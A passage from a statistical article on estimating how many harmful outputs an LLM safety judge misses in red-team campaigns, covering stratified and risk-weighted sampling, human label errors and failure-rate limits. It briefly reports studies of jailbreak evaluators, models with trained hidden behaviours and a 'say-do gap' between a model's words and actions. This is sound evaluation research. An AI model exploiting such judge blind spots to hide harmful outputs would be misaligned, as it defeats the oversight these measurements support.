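The third group should receive about two-thirds of the reading, even though it looks almost entirely safe, because it is so large that a tiny change in its harmful share would substantially change the number of misses. If the team instead read all 150 outputs in the first group, 250 in the second and 200 in the third, about 95% of the remaining variance would come from the third.

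With a simple random sample of 600, the standard error on the total of about 17 misses is 16. It falls to 13 when the team concentrates on the suspicious groups and to 10 with the best allocation. The best allocation also finds five or six failures on average, compared with one for the simple random sample. The team can use these to see what kinds of harm the judge misses.

The allocation depends on guesses about each group. If the team had guessed 0.01% for the last group, the rule would have given it about half of the reading. A small pilot sample can correct bad guesses about the suspicious groups but will provide little information about a group with so few failures.

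Stratification helps much less with the lower limit for recall. There is about an 85% chance that the 397 outputs sampled from the last group contain no failures. If they contain none, the usual formula gives zero uncertainty for that group. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, also gives zero because resampling a group with no failures never produces one. But the exact 95% interval for the group's harmful share still reaches 0.92%, or about 83 outputs. If the other two groups contained 13 misses as expected, recall would be about 79% with no misses in the last group and 34% with 83. The 34% figure is close to the lower limit from the simple random sample.

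*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with a statistical model of the judge's errors. A version that allows those errors to differ between groups did better when they actually differed. The paper leaves for future work how to direct human labels to the groups where they would reduce uncertainty most.

### Risk-score sampling at Pinterest

A score can also set each output's own chance of selection, which uses the score more precisely than sorting outputs into groups. Pinterest has run such a system daily for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses it to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. User reports cannot supply this figure, because people report only some of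 the harmful content they see.

The system gives each item a sampling weight of

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, and the company sets both exponents to 1. The small constant ε gives even an item with a very low score some chance of selection. Items without a score receive a substitute, such as the day's median. The final estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A red team could use the same formula, replacing the risk score with the judge's score and leaving out the views.

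Using the risk score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, to test how heavily sampling should rely on the score. Each sample in the table contains 10,000 items, and the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision.

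| Exponent on the risk score (γ) | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | about 1.9 | not stated |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.0 | about 4,300 |
| 2 | not stated | about 0.85 | about 800 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 | about 100 |

With an exponent of 4, reviewers would see many more violations, but their estimate of the total would be less precise. The system almost never selects low-scoring items, so any violation it finds among them receives a very large weight, and a few such items then determine the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that produces enough violations.

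A language model labels the samples for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. This makes large samples affordable, but the model is another judge that also makes errors. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of items are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. On the red team's 9,950 outputs, the same false positive rate would produce about ten false alarms, which people could read in under an hour.

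The model's misses are harder to correct. On one Pinterest policy, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's. A majority vote of three language-model labels was 5 points lower than the reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points higher. Pinterest had tuned the instructions for that policy to avoid false alarms, which may have lowered recall. In red-team grading, a second model may miss the same failures as the first, so people need to read some of the outputs that both passed.

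Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and weights their labels with the same selection probabilities. A separate test set could give the wrong error rates if, for example, risky content is harder to label. Because the human sample is drawn from the same design, the measured recall applies to the content the company is trying to measure.

### Estimates that depend on a few labels

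Two other studies published in 2026 grouped outputs by the judge's verdicts. Their results show how much a weighted estimate can depend on a few human labels.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained language models to describe hidden behaviours that the models had acquired in earlier training. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each description matched the real behaviour. To check it, Kutsyk and Zieliński divided the descriptions by behaviour, training method and verdict, took up to seven from each group, and showed them to four people and two AI models who did not know the verdicts. They corrected each match rate with the formula

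corrected rate = j × q⁺ + (1 − j) × q⁻

Here j is the share of descriptions the judge accepted, q⁺ is the share of raters' votes that agreed with those acceptances, and q⁻ is the share of votes that accepted descriptions the judge had rejected. The last term corresponds to the elusion rate.

For most behaviours, the correction did not change which of two training methods came out ahead. The exception was a model trained to name former German cities, which had also begun to bring up German nationalism. The judge accepted only 3% of one method's descriptions, but the corrected rate was 40%. If that is right, the judge's recall for this group was at most about 8%. However, human reviewers rechecked only about seven of the roughly 485 rejected descriptions, so each stood for about 70. One or two different votes per description would have changed the result considerably.

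Kutsyk and Zieliński also report an overall recall of 80% for the judge against the human majority. This appears to be an unweighted figure from a sample that deliberately overrepresented accepted descriptions. Such sampling distorts recall, although, as they correctly note, it does not distort precision.

*Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of models that can use software tools, weighted 83 human labels to represent 16,822 responses. The judge had classed 8.57% of the responses as a "say-do gap", in which a model's words and actions conflict. The estimate from the weighted human labels was 12.89%, with a 95% interval of 4.89% to 24.08%. The judge had classed about 86% of all responses as plain compliance, and people checked 24 of these and reclassified 2 as say-do gaps. Those two labels account for 7.2 percentage points of the human estimate, more than half of it.

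Weighting can also raise the recall estimate. In the same sample, the judge caught 38 of the 40 responses that people considered harmful, an unweighted recall of 95%. But the sample overrepresented the judge's misses, because 38 of the 83 labelled responses came from the group the judge called harmless, which made up only about 5% of all responses. The weighted recall is at least 99%. In most red-team campaigns, the judge calls nearly everything safe, so weighting lowers the estimate, often by a lot.

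### Published audits with the right denominator

Many papers check their judge by having people label a sample that includes outputs judged safe. These audits contain the information needed to calculate recall, but some papers divide the misses by the wrong total.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, a study of attacks in English and Hausa, reports a 9.6% miss rate, which is 26 misses out of all 270 labelled responses. It also reports a false positive rate of 3.7%, again out of 270, which means 10 false alarms. Its precision of 94.4% then implies about 168 correct flags, which leaves 66 responses that the judge correctly called safe.

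| | Judge flagged it | Judge called it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 168 | 26 |
| Harmless | 10 | 66 |

Of the 92 responses that the judge called safe, 26 were harmful, an elusion rate of 28%. The judge's true miss rate is much lower, at 13%, because it is the share of all 194 harmful responses that the judge missed. The judge flagged about the same share of the sample as of the full study, so weighting would change little. If the sample's rates hold for all 1,440 responses, about 71% of the attacks succeeded, compared with the 64.8% that the judge reported.

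*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for models that take spoken input. Human annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing which model had produced them, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided. The paper gives the false negative rate as 3 in 500, or 0.6%. The annotators considered only 186 of the responses harmful, so the rate should be 3 in 186, or 1.6%.

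A miss rate of 1.6% is still low, and the 95% lower limit for recall is about 96%. The wrong denominator would matter much more in a sample with few harmful responses. If only 20 of the 500 responses had been harmful, the paper's method would still have given 0.6% for three misses, but the judge would have missed 15% of the failures. Lin and colleagues also sampled from several models and attacks in set proportions and did not weight the counts, so the 1.6% applies to that mixture.

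*Remembering More, Risking More*, the study of agents with long-term memory, correctly measures the judge's recall against the harmful responses that a human annotator identified. The annotator checked 855 pairs of responses, each with one response produced with memory and one without. The judge caught 99% of the harmful responses with memory, 79 of the 83 without memory (95%), and all 81 violations that the annotator attributed to memory. Between 50% and 69% of its flags were correct.

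Recall varied somewhat within the combined figures. In the data set based on a university registrar's office, the judge missed 4 of about 27 harmful responses without memory, a recall of 85%. Recall also varied by type of violation, from 98% for breaches of confidentiality to 75% for inappropriate language or tone. In most of the type-specific misses, the judge flagged the response under the wrong heading, which would not matter to a red team that reads every flag.

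The paper does not explain how the 855 audited pairs were chosen, so it is unclear how far the figures generalise. One of the study's sets of test inputs contained only inputs that had already led to a violation in a pilot run. If many of the pairs came from that set, and the judge had identified those violations, the sample would favour the kinds of harm that the judge can detect.

### Re-review after a clean result

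Re-review cannot give a useful estimate of recall after a clean result, because with no confirmed flags the numerator of recall is zero. If reviewers find no harmful outputs either, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. If they find one, the estimate is 0%, even though a judge with 80% recall would miss a lone failure one time in five.

Re-review directly sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose people read 600 outputs chosen at random from the developer's clean run of 10,000 and find none harmful. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. This limit does not depend on the judge's recall, but it assumes that the people reading recognise harm when they see it. It is about 17 times as high as the 0.03% that the developer could have claimed with a perfect judge. To reach 0.03% through re-review alone, people would have to read all 10,000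 outputs.

Oversampling suspicious outputs raises this limit when reviewers find no failures. In the three-group example, people read only about one in 23 of the 9,000 outputs that looked safest. If they found no failures in any group, the data would still be compatible with about 68 failures in that last group, or 0.7% of the outputs judged safe. A simple random sample of the same size would lower the limit to 0.5%, but it would be less likely to find a failure if there is one.

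## Errors in the human labels

Seeding and re-review both treat a human verdict as the truth, but people make mistakes. Those mistakes can make a judge look either worse or better than it is.

A harmless seed lowers measured recall when the judge correctly passes it. In the running example, the judge flagged 48 of 60 seeds, or 80%. If six of the 12 missed seeds were harmless outputs that someone had wrongly confirmed as harmful, the judge's recall on the other 54 is 89%.

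A reviewer who overlooks harm usually raises measured recall. In the campaign with 50 confirmed flags, reviewers rechecked 600 outputs and found one failure that the judge had missed, which gave a recall estimate of 75%. If they overlooked a second one, the estimate should have been 60%.

This bias depends on which failures the reviewers overlook. If they overlook a fifth of the harm in both the flagged and unflagged outputs, the errors cancel and the estimate stays about right. More likely, subtle harm escapes both the judge and the reviewers, which makes measured recall too high.

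Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that a judge's recall against imperfect human labels is really its rate of agreement with the annotator. The US FDA makes this distinction in its guidance on medical tests, reserving "sensitivity" for comparisons with a trusted reference and using "positive percent agreement" for other comparisons.

### False finds when harm is rare

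Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless outputs as harmful. In a sample of 600 outputs that the judge passed, they will mistakenly flag about six. If the target model fails 0.03% of the time, the same sample contains at most about 0.2 real failures on average.

In the campaign with 50 confirmed flags, adding six false finds to one real one would raise the estimate of missed failures to about 116 and lower estimated recall from 75% to 30%. After a clean run, six false finds and no real ones would raise the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 0.5% to about 2%.

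Labelling every output would not help. If the reviewers' errors are independent of the judge's, it follows from the equations that Choi and colleagues give that measured recall is

(p × r × h + (1 − p) × f × g) / (p × h + (1 − p) × g)

If the true failure rate is 0.2%, the judge's recall is 80%, the reviewers' recall is 90%, and both have a false positive rate of 1%, then the judge's recall measured against the reviewers' labels is only 13%. This is because most of the outputs that the reviewers labelled harmful are harmless, and the judge correctly passed them.

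A team that knows the reviewers' error rates can correct the share of outputs they call harmful with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Dobi and colleagues use at Pinterest:

true rate = (observed rate − g) / (h − g)

If reviewers label seven of 600 outputs harmful, the observed rate is 1.17%. Suppose they overlook no harmful outputs, and let g be the rate at which they label harmless outputs harmful. If g is exactly 1%, the corrected rate is 0.17%, or one output in 600, which matches the true rate. But if g is 0.5%, the corrected rate is 0.67%, and if g is 1.2%, it is negative. Measuring g to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 outputs known to be harmless.

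Having someone else read the seven finds takes much less work. The second reviewer should see them mixed with ordinary outputs and without the earlier verdicts, because knowing that a colleague called an output harmful may sway their judgment. If the second reviewer also mislabels 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, independently of the first, the chance that they confirm any of the six false finds is only about 6%. Borderline outputs are harder to remove because both reviewers may misjudge them in the same way. Dobi and colleagues report that experts who recheck false finds mostly see material close to the policy line and rarely see plainly harmless content.

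### Harm that the first reviewer overlooked

A second review of the outputs that the judge passed but the first reviewer marked harmful can only confirm or remove those harmful labels, so it can raise the judge's measured recall but not lower it. It does not catch harmful outputs that both the judge and the first reviewer passed.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, and apply a third, more accurate test only where the two disagree. The FDA rejects the resulting estimates because the first two tests can agree and both be wrong. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity from the disagreements alone, even if the third test is always right. For a valid estimate, researchers also have to recheck some cases where the first two tests agreed.

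A random sample of those cases is enough in principle, and *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* shows that sampling can save a great deal of testing. When harm is rare, though, a small sample reveals little. If the first reviewer passed 593 of the 600 outputs and one of those 593 was harmful, a second review of 100 of them, chosen at random, would include it about one time in six. The team can also measure the reviewers' recall by hiding seeds in their queue. Those seeds may be easier to spot than natural failures, and they make harm more common, which can make reviewers more alert.

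### Carelessness and ambiguity

Careful rereading can correct a careless label, but it may not settle whether a borderline output is harmful. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, tried to separate careless errors from borderline cases using a legal search exercise from 2009. Law students and contract lawyers had labelled about 49,000 documents as relevant or irrelevant to seven requests. Research teams appealed 2,976 of these labels, and the senior lawyers, one for each request, overturned 2,652 in total.

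Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned labels. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, which left only about 5% that reasonable people could dispute. Most of the original errors were therefore careless.

The published counts imply that the first reviewers missed 22% of the documents finally judged relevant and wrongly accepted 3.7% of the irrelevant ones. The exercise deliberately included many disputed documents, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. They still suggest that a 1% rate of false finds is realistic.

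Experts are not fully consistent either. Grossman, one of the senior lawyers, reread ten of her rulings that Cormack had questioned, without seeing the earlier verdicts. She repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable. These were her most doubtful rulings, so her overall error rate was probably much lower.

Red-teaming papers often define harm loosely or not at all. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 of them and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Without a definition, reviewers have to decide for themselves how to label several common kinds of output.

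One source of error is partial compliance. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used 400 responses that three annotators had labelled as failed, partly successful or successful attacks. Mu counted partial success as success. Counting it as failure would have changed which responses entered the recall calculation.

Reviewers may also mislabel a willing answer whose instructions don't work. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted such an answer as harmful if it contained steps towards the goal. They did not count a response that agreed to explain bomb-making and then gave a recipe for sauce. For milder requests, such as fake news, the content had to be capable of causing harm. Applying this rule takes knowledge that a reviewer may lack. A programmer can judge whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim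 about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Dual-use facts, which have both innocent and harmful uses, are also hard to label. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, the most common failure was an answer that presented usable harmful information as history. Reviewers may disagree about whether such an answer is a history lesson or a set of instructions.

### How often expert labellers agree

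Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Two reviewers who each call a random 1% of outputs harmful will agree on 98% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and also works with more than two labellers and with ordered labels.

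In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator later relabelled some responses, which tests their own consistency over time. The table compares that result with agreement between people in two other studies.

| Labels | Responses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators (data used by Mu) | 400 | α = 0.82 |
| Two safety experts (*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*) | 270 | κ = 0.69 |
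| One annotator, twice (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*) | 124 | κ = 0.80 |

Researchers usually call values like these good, but a count of misses based on such labels can still be quite inaccurate. If the two safety experts each called about 72% of the 270 responses harmful, as the final labels did, a kappa of 0.69 means they disagreed on about 33. The judge disagreed with the final labels on 36, so some of its apparent errors may be responses on which the experts disagreed with each other.

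People and judges can also disagree most where the judge's own verdicts vary. The grader in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* judged each response five times. On 341 responses with split verdicts, a human annotator agreed with the grader's final verdict 56% of the time, which was no better than chance after the kappa correction. On 80 responses with unanimous verdicts, they agreed 79% of the time. The annotator repeated 93% of their earlier labels, but may have repeated some mistakes.

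Leaving out doubtful cases makes agreement look better. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had two experts label 100 counselling dialogues and excluded those with neutral verdicts, leaving 86 for comparing the judge with the experts' consensus. The judge's raw agreement with the experts was 78% to 87%, but kappa was still a modest 0.33 to 0.39.

### Verdicts when the policy is reworded

A judge's verdict should change when the definition of harm changes, but not when someone rewords the same definition. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of AI agents carrying out tasks. They rewrote a safety policy in several ways, and three annotators certified which rewrites kept its meaning. They also ran each judge repeatedly on identical instructions to see how many verdicts changed by chance.

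Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning can change a judge's verdicts. The largest effect was in Gemini 3 Flash, which changed 10.4 percentage points more verdicts after a rewrite that altered only the policy's sentence structure than it did on identical reruns. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest effect was 9.1 points, after a rewrite that moved the policy's exceptions to a separate section at the front. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger judge, changed no more verdicts after these rewrites than on identical reruns.

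Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, all but one of them from unsafe to safe. The judges were therefore following the policy's standard.

Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of the small judges' changed verdicts were on clear cases after a rewrite that kept the meaning, and they treat these changes as measurement failures. But the share would be about 30% even if changes had nothing to do with ambiguity, because half of the cases in the main sample were clear and three of the five rewrites kept the meaning. For GPT-5.6-sol the share was 31%, which chance can explain, since that judge changed no more verdicts after rewrites than on reruns. The results suggest that most of these judges were not much steadier on clear cases than on ambiguous ones.

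Weng and colleagues called a case ambiguous if its human labels differed under a strict and a lenient standard. About 10% of the cases in their main source were ambiguous. In a campaign where fewer than one in a thousand outputs are clear failures, borderline outputs could outnumber them even if their share were much smaller than 10%.

### Double labelling and two criteria

Independent double labelling reduces careless errors. Two people read every output without seeing each other's verdict or the judge's, and a third settles their disagreements. If each reader independently overlooks 20% of harmful outputs, both overlook only 4%, but if they overlook the same ones, the second reader catches none of the outputs the first missed. The second reading adds about 24 hours for 600 outputs, at the rate of 25 an hour that legal reviewers managed.

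An adjudicator can settle a borderline case, but another might decide differently. It is more informative to report recall twice, once with a lenient criterion that counts only clear harm and once with a strict one that also counts borderline outputs. The FDA similarly suggests counting ambiguous test results first as positive and then as negative instead of discarding them.

Suppose 10 of the 50 confirmed flags were borderline, and reviewers of the 600 unflagged outputs found one clear failure and three borderline ones.

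| Criterion | Confirmed flags | Found among 600 | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 1 | 17 | 71% |
| Strict | 50 | 4 | 66 | 43% |

The gap between the two rows shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of harm. It does not measure careless labeling errors, which can affect both rows. Each row also has a wide sampling error because it is based on only a few finds.

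### Latent-class models

Latent-class models try to estimate everyone's errors at once, without treating any grader as correct. They treat the true status of each output as unknown and infer it from the pattern of verdicts. For three graders with verdicts v₁, v₂ and v₃, the model is

P(v₁, v₂, v₃) = p × Π P(vⱼ | harmful) + (1 − p) × Π P(vⱼ | harmless)

Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares add up to 1, so the data give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the true failure rate, three recalls and three false positive rates. With only two graders, the data give three independent numbers for five unknowns, which is too few to determine them.

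Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the graders' errors are independent given an output's true label. Among harmful outputs, a reviewer must be no more likely to miss those the judge missed than those it caught. The same must hold for false alarms on harmless outputs. Subtle harm breaks this assumption. If all three graders tend to pass the same disguised failures, the model treats their agreement as evidence that those outputs are harmless, and its recall estimates are too high.

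*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without the assumption, when graders' errors can be related in any way, the verdicts alone are compatible with every failure rate from 0% to 100%. Requiring graders to flag harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones does not help, because the two rates could still be equal. Limits on the graders' error rates from outside the data would help, but finding them usually takes trusted labels.

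Repeated verdicts from one judge are not independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models each check every answer against a reference solution ten times. On a set where about half the answers were correct, a model's ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The standard latent-class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

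Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, which raised the coverage of those intervals to 90% on the half-correct set. This version generally needs at least five verdicts per item. It still can't recover the error rates if a judge gives the same verdict every time, because the repeats then add no information.

A latent-class model can also fit the data well and still be inaccurate. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of sensitivity, and it recommends reporting results from several. Any grader's recall is also hard to estimate when harm is rare, because a run of 10,000 outputs with a true failure rate of 0.03% contains only about three failures.

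## From recall to an upper limit on the failure rate

Once a red team has a lower limit on its judge's recall, it can turn a clean result into an upper limit on the target model's true failure rate. The upper limit depends on the transport assumption, which is that the judge catches the model's own failures as often as it catches the harmful outputs used to measure its recall.

### Dividing by recall

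Suppose people check every output that the judge flags and never confirm a harmless one. An output then becomes a confirmed failure only if it is harmful and the judge catches it. If p is the true failure rate and r is the judge's recall, the expected share of outputs that end up as confirmed failures is

q = r × p

and so p = q / r. The campaign provides an upper limit for q, and the seeds provide a lower limit for r. If both limits hold, then

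p ≤ (upper limit for q) / (lower limit for r).

The probability that at least one of the two limits is wrong by chance is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, so a 95% limit for p can allow 2.5% for each. In the running example, people confirmed no failures among 10,000 outputs, which gives an upper limit for q of 1 − 0.025^(1/10,000), or 0.0369%. The judge caught 48 of 60 seeds, which gives a lower limit for recall of 67.7%. The upper limit for the true failure rate is 0.0369% / 0.677, or about 0.055%. With a perfect judge, the limit would have been 0.03%.

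Dividing 0.03% by the estimated recall of 80% gives 0.0375%, but this treats the estimate as exact, and 60 seeds are too few to measure recall that precisely.

The 5% can be split unequally. Allowing 4% for q and 1% for recall lowers the limit to about 0.049%, but the team has to choose the split before seeing the results. Collecting more outputs helps more than adding seeds. With 20,000 clean outputs the limit falls to 0.027%, whereas with 120 seeds and the same 80% catch rate it only falls to 0.051%. The formula also works when there are confirmed failures. Three among the 10,000 outputs would give a limit of about 0.13%.

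### Surveys for animal disease

Veterinarians have used a similar calculation for decades. A country that wants to regain its official disease-free status after an outbreak has to test a sample of animals, and the test misses some infected ones. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives the probability that a survey detects at least one infected animal as

1 − (1 − Se × P*)ⁿ

Here Se is the test's sensitivity (its recall), n is the number of animals tested, and P* is the design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that the survey is meant to detect. Setting the probability to 95% and solving for P* gives

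P* = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / Se,

which is the limit for a perfect test divided by recall.

Surveyors more often solve for n. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* describes a survey for a tapeworm found in foxes. With a design prevalence of 1% and an assumed sensitivity of 78%, the survey needed 383 samples. The European Food Safety Authority had doubts about the sensitivity and repeated the calculation with a worst case of 76%, which raised the number to 393. The survey had collected 696 samples, enough under either assumption.

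A red team that uses a worst-case recall in this way should count the chance that the true recall is even lower. Using 67.7% for recall and allowing the full 5% chance of error for sampling would give a limit of 0.044%, but the total chance of error could be 7.5%.

Surveyors also investigate positive tests, just as red teams check flags. AusVet's calculator for surveys with no positive results assumes a specificity of 100% because follow-up work removes any false positives. But USDA APHIS, the American animal health agency, warns that a testing protocol with near-perfect specificity has lower sensitivity, and that the sample size has to reflect the sensitivity of the whole protocol. For a red team, r should therefore be the share of seeds that the judge flagged and reviewers then confirmed. If reviewers dismissed 3 of the 48 flagged seeds, r would be 45/60.

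Some surveys have to accept false positives. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, noted that most surveys until then had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that under their method, a survey supports a claim of freedom from disease if the number of positives is at or below a cutoff. A cutoff would work poorly for rare harm. A judge with a 1% false positive rate raises about 100 false alarms in 10,000 outputs, give or take 10, while a true failure rate of 0.03% would add only two or three correct flags.

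### A Bayesian version

Johnson, Su and colleagues (2004) developed a Bayesian approach to these surveys, in which the test's sensitivity and specificity have prior distributions instead of fixed values. The same idea suits a clean red-team run. If every value of recall is equally likely beforehand, the posterior distribution after catching 48 of 60 seeds and confirming no failures in 10,000 outputs is

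posterior(p, r) ∝ prior(p) × r⁴⁸ × (1 − r)¹² × (1 − rp)^10,000.

With a flat prior for p as well, there is a 95% probability that the true failure rate is below about 0.038%. This limit is lower than 0.055% mainly because the Bayesian calculation averages over plausible values of recall, whereas the earlier formula combines the worst values of recall and q.

The Bayesian limit depends on the prior for p. Under the Jeffreys prior, a common default that gives more weight to rates near zero, the limit is roughly 0.025%. That is lower than the 0.03% limit for a perfect judge without a prior, so the low limit is partly due to the prior. A team that reports a Bayesian limit should show it under several priors.

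Seeding affects the limit much more than the choice between these priors does. Without seeds, and with flat priors for both recall and the failure rate, the 95% upper limit after the same clean run is about 61%.

### Can a zero flag rate limit the true rate?

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which can correct for reviewers' errors, applies to judges too:

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

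If the judge flags nothing, the estimated failure rate is zero or negative. Checking flags by hand makes the effective false positive rate zero, so the estimate becomes 0 / recall, which is zero whether recall is 90% or 9%. The usual standard error is also zero.

In *Catching One in Five*, a study of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) use this to argue that a failure rate of zero from a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate unless there is independent human data. The table shows how far this holds for a clean run of 10,000 outputs with 60 seeds.

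| Seeds caught, of 60 | 97.5% lower limit for recall | 95% upper limit for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94% | 0.039% |
| 48 | 68% | 0.055% |
| 30 | 37% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 0.98% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 87% |
| 0 | 0% | none |

The claim is correct when recall may be zero, because a judge that never flags anything gives a clean result for every model. It fails once seeds show that recall is above zero. Seeds that people have confirmed are a form of independent human data, so the table is consistent with the claim as Zhang and colleagues qualify it, but the claim is too strong without that qualification. The Rogan–Gladen formula breaks down at zero because it gives a point estimate, but a clean run can still support an upper limit.

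### Corrections that use unchecked flags

Several recent methods estimate a failure rate from the judge's raw flags and a smaller set of human labels. This avoids checking every flag, but the false positive rate then becomes the main problem.

Covid testing shows why. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalysed a survey in Santa Clara County, California, where 1.5% of people tested positive and the test's measured false positive rate was 0.5%. The posterior distribution for the true rate had a second peak at zero, because false positives might have explained all the positive results. Standard approximations that assume a single peak miss some of this uncertainty. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) avoids these approximations by treating the survey positives, the known positives and the known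 negatives as three separate binomial samples.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* restricts an AI judge's recall and false positive rate to ranges estimated from human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when the judge's errors could differ between strata. If the ranges are wrong, however, collecting more data won't remove the resulting bias. For small errors, the bias from a mistaken false positive rate is (1 − p)/p times the bias from an equal mistake in recall, where p is the true failure rate. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, it is 999 times as large. In the simulations in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), specificity (one minus the false positive rate) likewise determines how well a low true rate can be recovered. When harm is rare, checking every flag by hand is therefore worth the effort, because it leaves recall as the only error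 rate to estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's flag rate and subtracts its average error on a random sample labelled by people. They prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates in large samples, but their simulations use true rates of at least 10%. The advantage disappears if the judge flags nothing and people find no harm in the random sample, because the estimate and its standard error are then both zero.

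The Rogan–Gladen correction is unstable when the judge is weak. Its variance grows with 1/J², where J is recall minus the false positive rate (Fiedler 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Fiedler also tested reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct another model's results. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A red team that seeds failures from last year's target model takes the same kind of risk.

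### The "Noisy but Valid" test

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the problem into a pass-or-fail test. The team sets a tolerance α and certifies the model only if it can reject the hypothesis that the model's failure rate is α or more. A judge grades a large set of outputs. People label a small random sample that the judge also grades, and comparing their labels with the judge's grades gives estimates of the judge's recall r and false positive rate g.

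If the true failure rate were exactly α, the judge would on average flag a share of

α′ = g + (r − g) × α.

The test certifies the model if the observed share falls below a threshold set somewhat lower than this. At the 5% level, the threshold is

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × g(1 − g)/m₀]

where n is the number of outputs that the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled sample. The three terms under the square root represent chance variation in the flags, uncertainty about recall, and uncertainty about the false positive rate. With fewer human labels the threshold falls, so the model is harder to certify.

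This works when failures are common. One of the simulations uses a tolerance of 25% and 100 human labels, so a model failing at exactly that rate would supply about 25 harmful outputs for measuring recall. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100 randomly chosen outputs would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average, and about 90% of such samples would contain none. Recall is then 0/0, and the threshold cannot be calculated. To collect 60 harmful outputs by random sampling, people would have to label about 60,000 outputs.

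The theoretical guarantee does not help here either, because it allows for an extra error that shrinks as the square root of m₁ grows and is therefore large when m₁ is zero or one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest using exact limits.

They also work out when grading with a judge is better than relying on the human labels alone. If recall is 80% and the failure rate and tolerance are both close to 0.1%, their condition requires a false positive rate below about 0.05%. Few judges are likely to achieve that unless people check the flags.

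Seeds can supply the missing harmful outputs. With 60 seeds, 48 of them caught, and no confirmed flags in 10,000 outputs, the team could use the formula to certify any tolerance above about 0.034%. That threshold is slightly too low. If recall were exactly 80%, a model with a 0.034% failure rate would produce a clean run about 6.5% of the time instead of 5%. The exact limits avoid this error. But with any formula, using seeds means relying on the transport assumption, because seeds come from elsewhere, while the harmful outputs in a random sample are the target model's own failures.

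### When recall is uneven

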